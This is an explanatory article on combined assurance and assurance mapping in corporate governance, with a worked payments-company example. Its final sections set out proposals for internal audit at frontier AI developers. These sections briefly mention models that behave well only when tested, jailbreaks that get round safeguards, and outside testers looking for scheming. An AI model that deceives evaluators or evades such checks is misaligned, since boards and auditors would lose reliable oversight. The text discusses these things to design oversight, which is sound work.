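# Combined Assurance and Assurance Mapping as a Model for Layered AI Auditing

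## What combined assurance is and where it came from

Combined assurance is the coordination of everyone who checks an organisation's risks, so that its board receives one account of those risks instead of many. They include managers, risk and compliance staff, internal auditors, and outsiders such as accounting firms and government inspectors. South Africa's corporate governance codes have recommended the practice since 2009. Elsewhere it is often called integrated assurance. Its main tool is the assurance map, a table that shows who checks each risk.

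Combined assurance exists because boards have trouble finding out what is happening in their companies. Most directors on a typical board are part-time and do not run the company, and most of what they know about it comes from the executives they oversee. Those executives may have reasons to make things sound better than they are. The Institute of Directors in Southern Africa's *King Report on Governance III* (2009) told audit committees to look out for such reasons, such as bonuses that depend on hitting reported targets.

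Companies respond by adding checkers, which creates new problems. The Chartered IIA, the British professional body for internal auditors, lists symptoms in its guidance *Is your assurance integrated*, including risk, audit and compliance reports that reach conflicting conclusions, and managers worn out by questionnaires from one control function after another. A risk can also go unreported because each team assumes another is covering it, and a director who reads every report carefully will still miss it.

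"Assurance" here means a judgement, backed by evidence, on whether an organisation manages its risks as it claims to. The Institute of Directors in Southern Africa's *King Report on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2016* (2016) defines it as "the diligent application of mind to evidence", which must result in a statement that raises confidence in the matter examined. Neither definition requires assurance providers to be independent. The King Report's glossary lists the managers who own a risk as possible assurance providers, alongside regulatory inspectors. A factory manager's report that the controls work is therefore assurance, but a board would be unwise to rely on it alone.

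### The three lines in an ordinary company

People usually sort these providers by their distance from the work. In a dairy that makes yoghurt for supermarkets, for example, the plant managers are the first line against contamination. They own the risk, run the pasteurisers, log the temperatures and halt production when a reading is wrong. The second line is a food-safety team at head office, which writes the testing standards, advises the plants, and objects when a plant manager wants to shorten a cleaning cycle. This team is still part of management, and its head ultimately answers to the same chief executive as the plant managers do.

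The third line is internal audit. Its staff check whether the plants and the food-safety team do what the board believes they do, rather than routinely testing the yoghurt themselves. They report to the board's audit committee, which also hears from the external auditors. To protect internal audit's independence, the Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025) keeps the head of internal audit, the chief audit executive, out of the executive team. This person may attend executive meetings by invitation and reports to an executive only on administrative and other non-audit matters.

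External assurers work outside the three lines. The dairy has an accounting firm that audits its financial statements, a government food inspector, and perhaps a certification company that the supermarkets insist on. The 2009 King report's examples of external assurers include auditors, regulators, actuaries, and geologists.

So everybody at the dairy has a role. Even so, the food-safety team, the internal auditors and the certification company may each ask a plant for the same temperature logs in a different format, while nobody checks the haulage firm whose lorries carry the yoghurt. The logs are an overlap and the lorries are a gap. (Some overlap is worth paying for. With contamination, a second independent look may be exactly what the board wants.)

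The three lines model sets out who runs the work, who challenges it and who audits the result. In combined assurance, the people in these roles, such as the food-safety team and the internal auditors, also compare their plans. They work from a shared list of risks, agree who will check what, and report jointly to the board. A company can fully staff all three lines and still not have combined assurance.

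### How the two ideas developed

The origin of the phrase "three lines of defence" is unclear. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, which proposes the model for AI companies, Schuett (2022) reports theories that trace it to the military, sport or quality control. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking supervisors, suggested something similar in 1999. The first explicit mention was probably in 2003, either in a report by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, or in a paper by Roman Kräussl.

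The FSA presented the model as something firms were already doing, not as its own invention. The Risk.net article *Op risk still at an early stage, says FSA* reports that the FSA's review gave feedback on practice at 22 UK financial firms. *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), by the risk-software company Protecht, recounts that the FSA noted in the review that many firms had already adopted the approach.

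The financial crisis of 2007–2008 made the three lines model popular. Risk management had failed at many banks, and supervisors began to recommend the model as part of the remedy. In 2010 two European federations, one of risk managers and one of internal auditors, published guidance with a diagram of it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international body for internal auditors, adapted the model for a position paper in 2013, and that version spread around the world. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the governance writer Norman Marks recalls asking IIA leaders at the time what the model was for. They answered that it explained internal audit's relations with management and the other checkers, and that they did not intend it as a framework for organisations to adopt, though many did.

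Combined assurance developed separately in South Africa, where it was formally introduced. The King Committee, chaired by the lawyer Mervyn King, has issued governance reports since 1994. The Institute of Directors in Southern Africa published the committee's third code, King III, as the *King Code of Governance for South Africa 2009* (2009). Under Principle 3.5, the audit committee should ensure that the company applies a combined assurance model, as "a coordinated approach to all assurance activities". The accompanying report adds that the combined work of management and of internal and external assurers should be enough to satisfy the audit committee that the company has dealt with its significant risks and has suitable controls. It also describes the audit committee as a check on the executives, so that assurers can keep their independence.

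The committee has since reworded the idea twice, changing its substance. The King III glossary emphasises efficiency, defining combined assurance as "integrating and aligning assurance processes" to get the most out of oversight and controls for the benefit of the audit and risk committee. The 2016 definition, in King IV, aims instead for an effective control environment, sound information for internal decisions, and external reports that readers can trust.

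King V came out on 31 October 2025 and applies to financial years from 1 January 2026, as the Basel Institute on Governance's *King V Report* records. Principle 12 covers assurance, and its practice on the combined model still mentions the control environment and external reports but no longer separately mentions information for internal decisions. Under King III, in 2009, the audit committee was responsible for the arrangement. Under King V the governing body as a whole is accountable, though it may delegate the work to the audit committee, and a statutory audit committee keeps its legal duties.

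Under King V, the activities to combine are those of line management, specialist risk and compliance functions, internal auditors, external auditors, specialist providers such as safety assessors and fraud examiners, and regulatory inspectors. The board should also require assurance providers' work to be "free from any actual or perceived bias and interference". King V is not law, but an organisation that claims to follow it applies the principles and explains any recommended practice that it has changed or left out.

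Meanwhile, the IIA was also moving towards coordination. Its revision of the three lines paper (IIA, 2020) removed "defence" from the title, placed the first two lines together under management, and put more weight on collaboration. Its professional standards go further. Standard 9.5, which the IIA reprints in its newsletter *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), requires the chief audit executive to "coordinate with internal and external providers of assurance services" and to consider relying on their work, though not to actually rely on it.

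On 8 July 2026 the IIA replaced its position paper with a new statement on the three lines, written mainly for boards, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page. The roles are unchanged. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) explains that the new material covers accountability, independence and coordination, including with external assurers. The IIA describes integrated assurance as "a more mature form of coordination" but "not a structural requirement".

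That is softer than King V. A South African board that follows the code must explain itself if it does not use combined assurance, whereas the IIA leaves the choice to each organisation. In March 2026 the Society for Corporate Governance had asked the IIA to keep the model conceptual and to avoid wording that companies might read as prescriptive (Morrison, 2026, *Society Submits Comment Letter on Draft Update to the Three Lines Model*). Regulators are another reason for caution. *Integrated vs coordinated assurance*, guidance from the English accountancy body ICAEW, suggests that regulators who want a clear separation between the lines will accept coordinated assurance more readily than integrated assurance.

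### Criticism, adoption and evidence

Combined assurance inherits whatever is wrong with the three lines underneath it. In 2015 Arndorfer and Minto, whose argument Schuett summarises, set out four weaknesses in the model as financial institutions had used it:

- First-line staff face a trade-off between profit and caution, and their incentives have historically favoured profit.
- Second-line staff often lack independence. They work close to the profit-seekers and can pick up their appetite for risk.
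- Second-line staff also often lack the skill to challenge what the first line does.
- Internal audit depends on the knowledge and experience of individual auditors, which may be inadequate.

In 2018, Davies and Zhivitskaya described a false sense of security: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". At the dairy, a plant manager might let a borderline reading pass, expecting the food-safety team to catch it, and the food-safety team might relax because the auditors are due in the spring. Zhivitskaya had earlier raised the problem that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Coordination does little to solve this problem, because several teams can share their work faithfully while all relying on the same edited logs.

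Combined assurance should do more about the complaints from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB). FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) calls the three lines model "a force for good" and then lists siloed knowledge and disputed accountabilities among the difficulties it has contributed to. The IIA's 2026 revision of the model may not have helped with the disputes. Marks objects that the IIA now defines the second line as roles that offer expertise, support, monitoring and challenge, which is so broad that information security and finance fall into both the first and second lines. Marks also asks what decision of a board or of senior management the model changes.

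Schuett, who defends the three lines of defence model, accepts that its shortcomings are real but does not think they invalidate the model as a whole, and points out that it has improved over the years. The rival designs mostly add lines. Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth, made up of supervisors and external auditors working closely with internal audit, and other writers developed a version with five. Davies and Zhivitskaya replied that extra lines would overcomplicate matters and that neither firms nor regulators wanted a new structure. They still rated the existing model "the most carefully articulated risk management system" yet developed. British internal auditors make a narrower case in the Chartered IIA's *The three lines of defence*. They accept that the model is "not a silver bullet" and that much depends on internal audit's standing and resources, but argue that an audit function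 in the wrong place in the hierarchy cannot properly help a board to challenge management.

The model is widely used. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% reported that their organisation followed it. The survey excluded people who did not know the model, which probably raises the figure. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said they had implemented it, including 96% of those at financial institutions. Both surveys rely on reports from auditors, whose professional body promotes the model. Coordination lags well behind adoption. In a 2026 Wolters Kluwer survey cited by the IIA, only 9% of respondents described their organisation's integrated assurance as mature.

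The three lines model is popular, but in 2022 Schuett could find no high-quality study showing that it reduces risk. The closest evidence concerned internal audit alone. A survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited business units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. A study of Denmark's 500 largest companies linked first- and second-line practices to better financial performance, which does not show that they reduce risk.

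Schuett offers admittedly speculative reasons for the shortage. Researchers cannot feasibly run randomised trials on how companies organise themselves, and they may prefer to study profits, which practitioners care about more. The model's flexibility also makes it hard to measure, because two companies can both report having three lines but have set them up quite differently.

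## How an assurance map is built and used

An assurance map is a grid that lists risks down the side and the providers who check them across the top. Each cell records how well that provider checks that risk. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) list the map as one way a chief audit executive can coordinate assurance, but do not require it.

The IIA's current advice on the subject is the practice guide *Coordination and Reliance* (May 2025). It replaced a 2018 guide on assurance maps and older guides on coordination and on reliance, which is one provider's use of another's work in place of its own testing. An accompanying IIA workbook contains an example map and a blank one, and a companion tool helps auditors assess how far they can rely on others. Each organisation chooses the risk categories, providers and rating scale for its map.

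### Building the map

The mapmaker, usually an internal auditor or someone from the risk team, starts by collecting what the organisation already knows about its risks. The IIA's *Developing a Risk-based Internal Audit Plan* (2025) suggests the strategic plan, committee minutes, regulators' reports, earlier audits and the risk register, which is management's running list of risks. Informal conversations add details that people leave out of documents. Internal auditors should use the register as a basis only after reviewing it and concluding that the company's risk management works. A risk that nobody wrote down gets no row on the map, so nobody will notice if it lacks assurance.

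Next the mapmaker groups the risks. Most organisations can start from four broad categories (strategic, financial, operational and compliance), but a map with only four rows would hide most of the detail. PwC's *A chance to reframe Internal Audit* recommends going down a level or two, for example from technology to data management to data quality. The teams also have to agree on names for the risks, which many have not done. In a 2025 Wolters Kluwer survey of 850 audit and assurance professionals, cited in PYA's *The Aligned Assurance Model* (2026), 64% reported that their organisation kept more than one risk library. If compliance lists "third-party risk" and purchasing lists "vendor continuity", somebody has to decide whether the two belong in the same row.

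In ICAEW's *10 steps to create an assurance map* (2018), the mapmaker then asks senior managers and the audit committee how much assurance each risk needs, before anyone lists the providers. This order is sensible because the committee sets its standard before it knows which providers meet it.

The list of providers is usually longer than people expect. It may include the company's health and safety, information security, legal and quality teams, as well as outsiders such as regulators and the penetration testers a company hires to try to break into its systems. PwC advises complex organisations to include only the functions with the largest roles in managing risk.

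Finding out what each provider checks takes the most work. The Chartered IIA describes three ways to do it. The mapmaker can ask each team to describe its own checks, which produces inconsistent answers and can feel like paperwork. Internal auditors can fill in the map from their own knowledge and daily conversations, which disturbs nobody but can take a long time. Or they can reuse managers' assessments of their own controls.

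ICAEW recommends interviews that cover who does the check, how often, what qualifications they have, and who receives the report. Interviewers should also ask whether the activity is assurance or business as usual. For example, a manager who approves invoices is operating a control, while one who reviews a month of approvals and reports whether the control worked is giving assurance.

ICAEW then rates each check by its breadth, depth and frequency, and by the provider's competence and which line the provider belongs to. If a company's map leaves out these ratings, its board may rely on checks of very uneven quality. ICAEW calls one version of this problem "false assurance", in which the reader believes that a check was broader or deeper than it was.

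The mapmaker can now compare the assurance each risk gets with the assurance the committee wanted, and mark the gaps and overlaps. PwC would show the draft first to the providers to correct, and then to senior management and the board. The providers agree a joint plan, which may mean moving tests to different months, sharing reports or relying on one another's work. Under ICAEW's steps, every action has a named person and a timeline.

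The audit committee receives a condensed version of the map with a covering report. It doesn't need every cell, but it does need to see the gaps, and PwC reads the IIA's standards as requiring internal audit to disclose them. The mapmaker then updates the map when there are new risks or policies. ICAEW adds that it should also be updated when the person who does the checking changes. If a team earned a high rating through one experienced examiner, that rating may be wrong after the examiner leaves.

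### A worked example

In this invented example, a company processes card payments for small shops, and its board worries about four risks: fraud, a data breach, the failure of a supplier, and misstated accounts. Five providers check them. On the map, a rating of 0 means no check, 1 means the provider reads reports or asks questions without testing anything, 2 means it tests some of the main controls, and 3 means it tests all of them. For every risk, the audit committee wants a rating of at least 2 from someone other than the managers who own that risk.

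| Risk | Operating managers | Risk and compliance team | Internal audit | Accounting firm | Card-security assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data breach | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Supplier failure | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misstated accounts | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The company has no independent assurance over supplier failure. A single data-centre firm carries every payment the company handles. The managers who chose that firm and negotiated the discount meet it monthly and once a year practise switching part of the traffic to a backup. They may be doing this well, but they have a stake in the decision and nobody else has checked their work.

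Data security has the opposite problem. The risk and compliance team, internal audit and the outside assessor all test it between April and June, so the same engineers pull the same access logs three times. Nobody tests it from July to March. Ratings alone would not reveal this, which is a good reason to record test dates on the map too.

The company keeps the assessor's spring test, because the card networks require it, and the risk and compliance team moves its own test to October. Internal audit proposes to stop testing the card-processing servers and rely on the assessor for those, which would free 25 of the 40 days it spends on data security. It will use those days to observe the next switch to the backup from start to finish and test whether the backup can carry a full day's payments. The compliance team will read the supplier's accounts and contract. On the next map, supplier failure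 should have a 2 from internal audit and a 1 from compliance, enough to meet the committee's standard.

A high number on this map means that somebody checks the risk thoroughly, not that the risk is under control. The assessor could test every server and find most of them insecure, so some companies also put the latest results on the map.

### Relying on someone else's test

Internal audit still has to decide whether the assessor's work is good enough to use. Under the IIA's standards, the chief audit executive should consider the assessor's competence and objectivity, including any conflicts of interest and reporting lines. The executive should also consider what the work covered, whether the method was careful, and whether sufficient evidence supports the findings.

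In the example, the assessor is well qualified and follows a published method. The company pays the assessor, who would like to be hired again, so internal audit records a conflict of interest and asks for the working papers instead of accepting the certificate. It repeats a few of the tests and gets the same results. When it reads the scope, it finds that the assessor tests only systems that handle card numbers. The company also stores passport scans from the shopkeepers it signs up, on a server the assessor has never looked at, so the assessor's 3 should have been a 2. Internal audit relies on the assessor's work for the card systems and continues to test the passport server itself.

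PwC describes internal audit's reliance on other teams as a spectrum from low to high. Where internal audit can rely on very little, PwC suggests asking whether the auditors have done enough to understand the other teams or whether those teams are too weak to rely on. Senior management should hear about weak teams. Whatever the degree of reliance, the chief audit executive must document the basis for it and remains responsible for internal audit's conclusions.

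When internal audit relies on another provider, its auditors may confirm that effective assurance is operating "rather than auditing the business activity itself", as IIA-Australia's *Coordination and Reliance* (2025) explains. This is cheaper, but the company loses a second check of the activity. Suppose the assessor samples 20 of the 200 card servers and the sample leaves out one that still has its factory password. A fresh audit would have drawn its own sample and might have caught it. An auditor who reads the assessor's papers can spot careless sampling but will not find that server, because it is not in the papers.

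The mapmaker should lower internal audit's rating for data breach from 3 to 2 when internal audit starts relying on the assessor's tests. Otherwise, the board will count two full tests of the card servers where there was only one. Auditors who stop testing servers may also lose the ability to tell a good assessor from a bad one after a few years.

The IIA's *Combined assurance* (2022) adds that providers may disagree about how severe a risk is. An assessor focused on card numbers may rate a weakness as minor even though it would let a thief reach the passport scans. But relying on another provider's work has clear advantages, especially where that provider has skills that internal audit lacks. At the payments company, reliance looks worthwhile because not retesting the card servers frees the days needed for the first independent test of the supplier.

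### Who should own the map

Someone has to maintain the map and decide what goes in its cells. According to the Chartered IIA's *Assurance mapping*, "only a CAE [chief audit executive] or head of risk" is in a position to create it, so the job could fall to either the third line or the second.

Internal audit's supporters point to its independence and its access to the board. They argue that it can report when a powerful executive's risk has no outside check, and that it has no operating work to protect. Decaux (2015), in *Internal Auditing and Organizational Governance*, interviewed people involved in combined assurance and concluded that internal audit has a pivotal role. At the South African bank FirstRand, according to Huibers's *Combined Assurance* (2015), a member of the executive committee sponsored the project, the audit committee endorsed it, and internal audit led the implementation.

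The reasons for having the second line own the map are mainly practical. Risk and compliance staff often keep the risk register already, and they work closely enough with operations to learn quickly that a supplier has changed or a check has stopped. A map that the auditors revise once a year can be wrong for months. If internal audit owned the map, its independence would also be in question, because the auditors would be rating their own column. The IIA warns that responsibility for first- or second-line functions can impair internal audit's independence, but such arrangements are common. In the IIA's 2022 survey of 495 North American audit heads, 27% said they managed their organisation's risk management programme.

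But a head of risk has at least as much reason to rate the second line generously, and normally reports to the chief executive, who may not want the board to see an embarrassing gap. Most published advice comes from auditors' professional bodies and firms that sell audit services, so it unsurprisingly usually favors internal audit.

The risk team could keep the entries current, while internal audit tests a sample of the ratings and presents the map to the audit committee. Someone independent of both could occasionally check internal audit's column. ICAEW makes a senior sponsor accountable for the map, regardless of who draws it. This at least gives the audit committee one person to question, though a sponsor who also owns several of the risks would be a poor choice.

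### How many organisations do this

The best figures on uptake date back to 2015, when the IIA's research foundation asked internal auditors whether their organisation had a formal combined assurance model, as part of the survey that also covered the three lines. Huibers reports that 41% of the 10,417 who answered did not know the concept. Among those who did, 40% said their organisation had adopted it, including 8% whose board or audit committee had not yet approved it. That comes to about 24% of everyone who answered.

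Adoption among those who knew the concept was around 50% in Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia and 25% in North America. Among adopters, only 60% said that internal audit issued a written combined assessment, so many may have been coordinating their work without giving the board the single account that combined assurance is supposed to produce.

Decaux and Sarens (2015), in *The Determinants of Combined Assurance Adoption*, asked what sort of organisation takes it up. They surveyed internal auditors between April and June 2014 through the IIA's national institutes and received 264 responses, of which 186 were complete enough to use. Some 45.7% of the 186 reported that their organisation had adopted combined assurance to some extent. The researchers then tested 13 possible predictors together and reported five as significant:

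- a board committee with responsibility for overseeing risk management
- more mature oversight of risk
- a larger number of assurance providers
- a more independent board
- an external auditor from the Big Four accounting firms.

The Big Four result is doubtful because its printed test statistic, 1.498, is too small for the reported 5% significance level. Either the number is a misprint or the result is not significant at that level. Company size, a stock-exchange listing and being a bank did not predict adoption, although the researchers had expected them to. The sample was small and voluntary, and only 2.2% of it came from the Americas. The survey also cannot show causation, since adopting combined assurance may lead a company to rate its own risk oversight as more mature.

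The link with mature oversight does fit their case studies, which drew on interviews at several organisations. From these, Decaux derived six components of a sound implementation, in this order: mature risk management, awareness of the idea, a champion, an assurance strategy, mapping, and a combined report. Without a well-developed risk process, Decaux and Sarens ask, "what are assurance providers going to assure?" A company therefore needs a decent list of risks before it buys mapping software.

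The more recent figure that the IIA cites, 9% with mature integrated assurance, comes from Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells audit software. The company ran a live poll during its own webinar on integrated assurance on 11 February 2026. In the poll, 28% said that their organisation had not started, 32% that it was planning or piloting, and 31% that it had partly implemented integrated assurance. The company's announcement puts 91% "in the early stages", but that includes the 31% with partial implementation. Without them, the figure is 60%.

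The respondents had chosen to attend a webinar on how to build integrated assurance, so they may have been more interested in it than most, or further behind and looking for help. The 9% also does not show a decline from the 40% in 2015, because the 2015 question was not about maturity. When Wolters Kluwer asked about obstacles, 34% chose misaligned risks and controls across the three lines, and 19% chose infrastructure and technology, which software could most directly remove.

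These surveys all rely on self-reporting. Prinsloo and Maroun (2020), in *An exploratory study on the components and quality of combined assurance*, instead examined what large listed South African companies had published in their reports and on their websites. They found conservative models that concentrated on specific disclosures and used few assurance methods. Companies may do more than they publish, but even large companies in the country where combined assurance began were mostly describing something narrower than a joint check on all their main risks.

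### Whether it makes reports more credible, or companies safer

Several studies have examined whether outsiders trust a company more when it describes its combined assurance. South Africa suits this research because listed companies there publish integrated reports, which cover financial and other performance together. Zhou, Simnett and Hoang (2019), in *Evaluating combined assurance as a new credibility enhancement technique*, found that analysts' forecasts were more accurate, and closer to one another, for companies that gave details of combined assurance. Among companies about which investors had less information, those that gave these details also had a narrower bid–ask spread, which is the difference between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share. The spread tends to widen when traders fear that others know something they do not.

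Zúñiga Pérez and Pincheira Lucas (2025), in *Combined Assurance Models and Sustainability Assurance*, studied 630 reports by companies on the Johannesburg exchange from 2013 to 2015. Companies that disclosed a combined assurance model had narrower spreads and smaller forecast errors, whereas assurance of the integrated report alone did not significantly improve forecasts. But they recorded only whether a company had a model, not how good it was. Better-run companies may also be easier to forecast and more likely to adopt combined assurance, which would produce the same pattern.

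Hoang and Phang (2020), in *How Does Combined Assurance Affect the Reliability of Integrated Reports*, ran three experiments, each giving investors a different reason to doubt a company's report: bad news, an auditor's note about uncertain estimates in the non-financial information, or an auditor's note about possible manipulation of the accounts. In each case, telling participants about combined assurance restored their trust in the report and their willingness to invest. This is good evidence that describing combined assurance persuades people, but it is also slightly worrying, because participants responded to what the company told them about its checks, and a company with weak checks could tell them the same thing.

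None of these studies measured whether combined assurance reduces risk. They measured adoption, forecast errors, share spreads and investors' opinions, but not frauds, breaches or supplier failures. Schuett found the same gap for the three lines model. A useful study might follow companies that adopted combined assurance in different years and compare their losses before and after adoption. Researchers would have to be careful about what they counted, because better checking uncovers problems that used to go unrecorded. For example, the payments company will probably record more supplier incidents in the year after it starts testing its supplier.

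## Proposals to apply the model to AI developers

AI companies employ many people who worry about risk, but it is often unclear whether researchers, lawyers or policy staff are responsible for managing it. In December 2022 Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed using the three lines model to clarify who is responsible. The journal *AI & Society* accepted a revised version of the paper in October 2023.

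The proposal is for research labs such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind and for large technology companies such as Microsoft and Meta. It mainly aims to prevent harm to society, rather than lawsuits or bad publicity for the company. Schuett found no public evidence that either group used the model, although the large technology companies seemed to have internal audit departments.

### Who would do what

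In Schuett's version, the people who build AI systems own the risks. At a lab, the lead researcher on each project is responsible, and at a technology company it is the manager of each AI product or, where AI is only part of a product, whoever leads that part. Responsibility rises through middle managers to the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against splitting it between several executives because that tends to dilute it. Managers in this first line identify risks, estimate their severity, choose safeguards, comply with the law and report to the board.

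In Schuett's proposal, risk, legal and compliance teams are the second line. They supply expertise that the researchers lack, draft policies, and challenge how the first line manages risk. A chief risk officer is the single person accountable for the process. The large technology companies already had risk teams, but these mostly dealt with business risks. Schuett would widen their job instead of creating a separate AI risk team, because a separate team could blur responsibility. Most labs had no risk team. Lawyers are second line if they only write opinions, but first line if they are responsible for ensuring that the company complies.

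Schuett thinks companies should arguably avoid giving the second-line work to their existing safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, because these teams "rarely consider themselves as being responsible for risk management". A company that did so anyway would have to teach them the new role, perhaps through workshops.

Independence is also a problem, because someone who designed a model's safeguards is a poor choice to challenge them. Schuett's sample organisation chart puts a head of alignment, who works on making models behave as intended, among the first-line research leads. But following Schuett's advice could leave the risk team without most of the people who can tell a good test from a bad one, since they may work on the lab's safety teams. The risk team could then easily have the weakness that critics see in banks' second lines, which often lack the skill to challenge the first.

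Internal audit, the third line, checks the other two and reports to the board. Its staff could interview research leads, attend development meetings, and hire a "red team" of outsiders to attack a model to find its weaknesses. They could also review the company's safety framework, its published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Technology companies that already have an internal audit department would need to extend its work to AI, while labs without one would need to create the function, even if they assign it to only one person.

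### Three claimed benefits

Schuett argues that the model would close gaps, expose ineffective practices and inform the board. There are no good studies to draw on, so the argument rests on plausibility.

Gaps can arise when nobody owns a risk that is spread across many products, or when a risk's owner lacks the time or expertise to manage it. Giving every risk an owner should prevent some of these gaps, and auditors can look for the rest. To answer the possible objection that gaps are rare or minor, Schuett cites cases classed as moderate or severe in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. This is weak evidence because the database does not show that the failures happened because a risk had no owner, and Schuett accepts that the link is speculative. Schuett also thinks a company needs both the model and able, willing staff, though a sceptic might say the staff matter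 more. In 2022 Schuett thought it "likely" that the model would uncover some gaps, but the published version says only that this is "plausible".

The case for finding ineffective practices is stronger. Any complicated procedure has flaws, and the people who wrote it are badly placed to see them. A company might rely on a single list of risks, or forget that somebody could steal a model before its release, and still have procedures that look fine on paper. One objection is that companies are already careful when the stakes are high. Schuett would not want to rely on that, and notes that Anthropic had published an account of its own difficulties in evaluating models. Another objection is that some companies already have people who do this work, but as far as Schuett knew, it was not their main job, and they lacked the independence from management that internal auditors should have.

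The third benefit is a better-informed board. Outside auditors could also inform it, but Schuett thinks they may lack context, may not have access to sensitive research, and usually assess the company at only one point in time. Internal audit should therefore work alongside them. A more troubling objection is that people in other industries often see internal auditors as arriving too late, or siding with the managers they should be monitoring. Schuett replies that this depends on how a company sets up the function and whom it hires. That is probably right, but it means a board cannot count on being better informed just because the company has an audit team.

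### Internal audit and combined assurance

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023, revised 2024), Schuett examines the third line in more depth and refers to combined assurance by name. Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. None of them seemed to have an internal audit function at the time.

In this account, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report. For example, the board may hear that a new model has passed its evaluations for dangerous abilities. Schuett gives four reasons to be careful with such results. The developer may not have tested for some abilities. Results from the lab may not hold in ordinary use. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. Most tests record what a model does but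 not why, so a model that behaves well only when tested would pass. Internal auditors could question how the company chooses its tests, sit in on staff discussions of the results and, if they have the skills, test for deception themselves.

Internal auditors could also check whether the company follows its safety framework. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, which gives the people involved a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. An engineer who saw colleagues giving in to that incentive could tell internal audit, which could tell the board without the information leaving the company.

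Internal audit would be one assurer among several, and Schuett worries about what happens when their work does not fit together. A board might believe that the safety framework is effective without knowing that the company has not implemented parts of it. Schuett saw four obstacles to aligning the assurers of AI developers:

- There was not much to align. Assurance consisted mainly of evaluations and red teaming, and hardly anyone checked developers' internal governance.
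- Good practice in AI assurance was still emerging.
- The safety practices and governance structures that assurers examine were changing too.
- Developers did not seem aware of the need for alignment, and Schuett knew of no policymaker or scholar who had raised it either.

Schuett proposes five remedies. First, developers should get more assurance by setting up internal audit and commissioning audits of whether their safety frameworks are adequate and whether developers follow them. Second, all assurers should use the same terms, risk categories, thresholds and threat models (descriptions of how harm could come about). Third, assurers should submit integrated reports where appropriate. Fourth, outside organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour, such as METR and Apollo Research, should share their protocols, results and difficulties. Fifth, developers should support research on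 assurance methods without influencing it.

The order makes sense, since a board would learn little about how the company is run from a joint report based only on model tests. If every tester uses the same threat model, though, they will all miss whatever it leaves out, so it may be worth having at least one tester who starts without it.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has limits and can slow a developer down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its risk assessments, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months more. Schuett argues that such delays can be in a developer's interest, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Senior managers can also capture internal audit through informal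 influence, which is one reason to have outside assurers as well. Few people know both AI and auditing, so Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. Schuett would not rely on developers to adopt internal audit voluntarily, because they should not be able to "grade their own homework", and expects regulation will eventually be necessary.

### Designing the audit function

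Schuett left open how a developer would set up internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides this into four choices: what to audit, who does it, how often, and what information the auditors see.

They compare audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance. They rate each by how quickly its findings go out of date, what it costs, and how much it slows down releases. Model audits score high on all three counts, system audits medium, and governance audits low. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the reasons for them are sensible:

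- **Model audits** look directly at dangerous abilities. They need scarce specialists and can hold up a release, and people keep inventing new "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. They also cannot protect against the theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- **System audits** cover security, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills, and the controls change more slowly. These audits can establish whether the company would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.
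- **Governance audits** examine who makes decisions and on what information. They are cheap because they rely mostly on documents and interviews, but good documents can hide bad practice. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, and attackers still got in through a known flaw that it had not patched.

Gomez and colleagues also rate a combination of all three. It costs the most, but they expect its findings to last well because one layer can compensate when another weakens. This seems too optimistic, because a new jailbreak makes the findings about the model wrong whatever else the auditors looked at. Good monitoring may limit the damage, but the auditors still have to test the model again.

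An AI developer can staff its audit function with employees, an outside firm, or a mixture. Employees know the company and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm is quick to set up and looks more independent, but sensitive data has to leave the company, and the firm may have a conflict of interest if it also sells consulting. Gomez and colleagues favour an employed chief audit executive who brings in specialists, even though this takes more coordination. A company can also change its arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo started with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018, then shared the work, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

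Annual audits of high-risk areas are normal in other industries, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a developer would release about three between annual audits. Auditing everything quarterly would take too much of the safety staff's time. Gomez and colleagues propose keeping annual audits for governance and stable systems, auditing more often where risks are highest or after serious incidents, and adding rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Automated checks could run continuously on logs and access controls, though the automation would also need auditing.

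Auditors' access to information limits what they can conclude. They can assess what a company intends from its organisation charts and policies, and whether its controls are well designed from its procedures and system documents. They need interviews and incident records to find out whether staff follow those procedures. Testing a model requires technical access, which carries the greatest security risk. Companies can reduce that risk by limiting access instead of refusing it. OpenAI, for instance, gave Apollo Research time-limited access to the internal reasoning of two models so that it could look for scheming. Gomez and colleagues say that if a company cannot allow even this much, its auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain what they could not check.

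### Two meanings of "layered"

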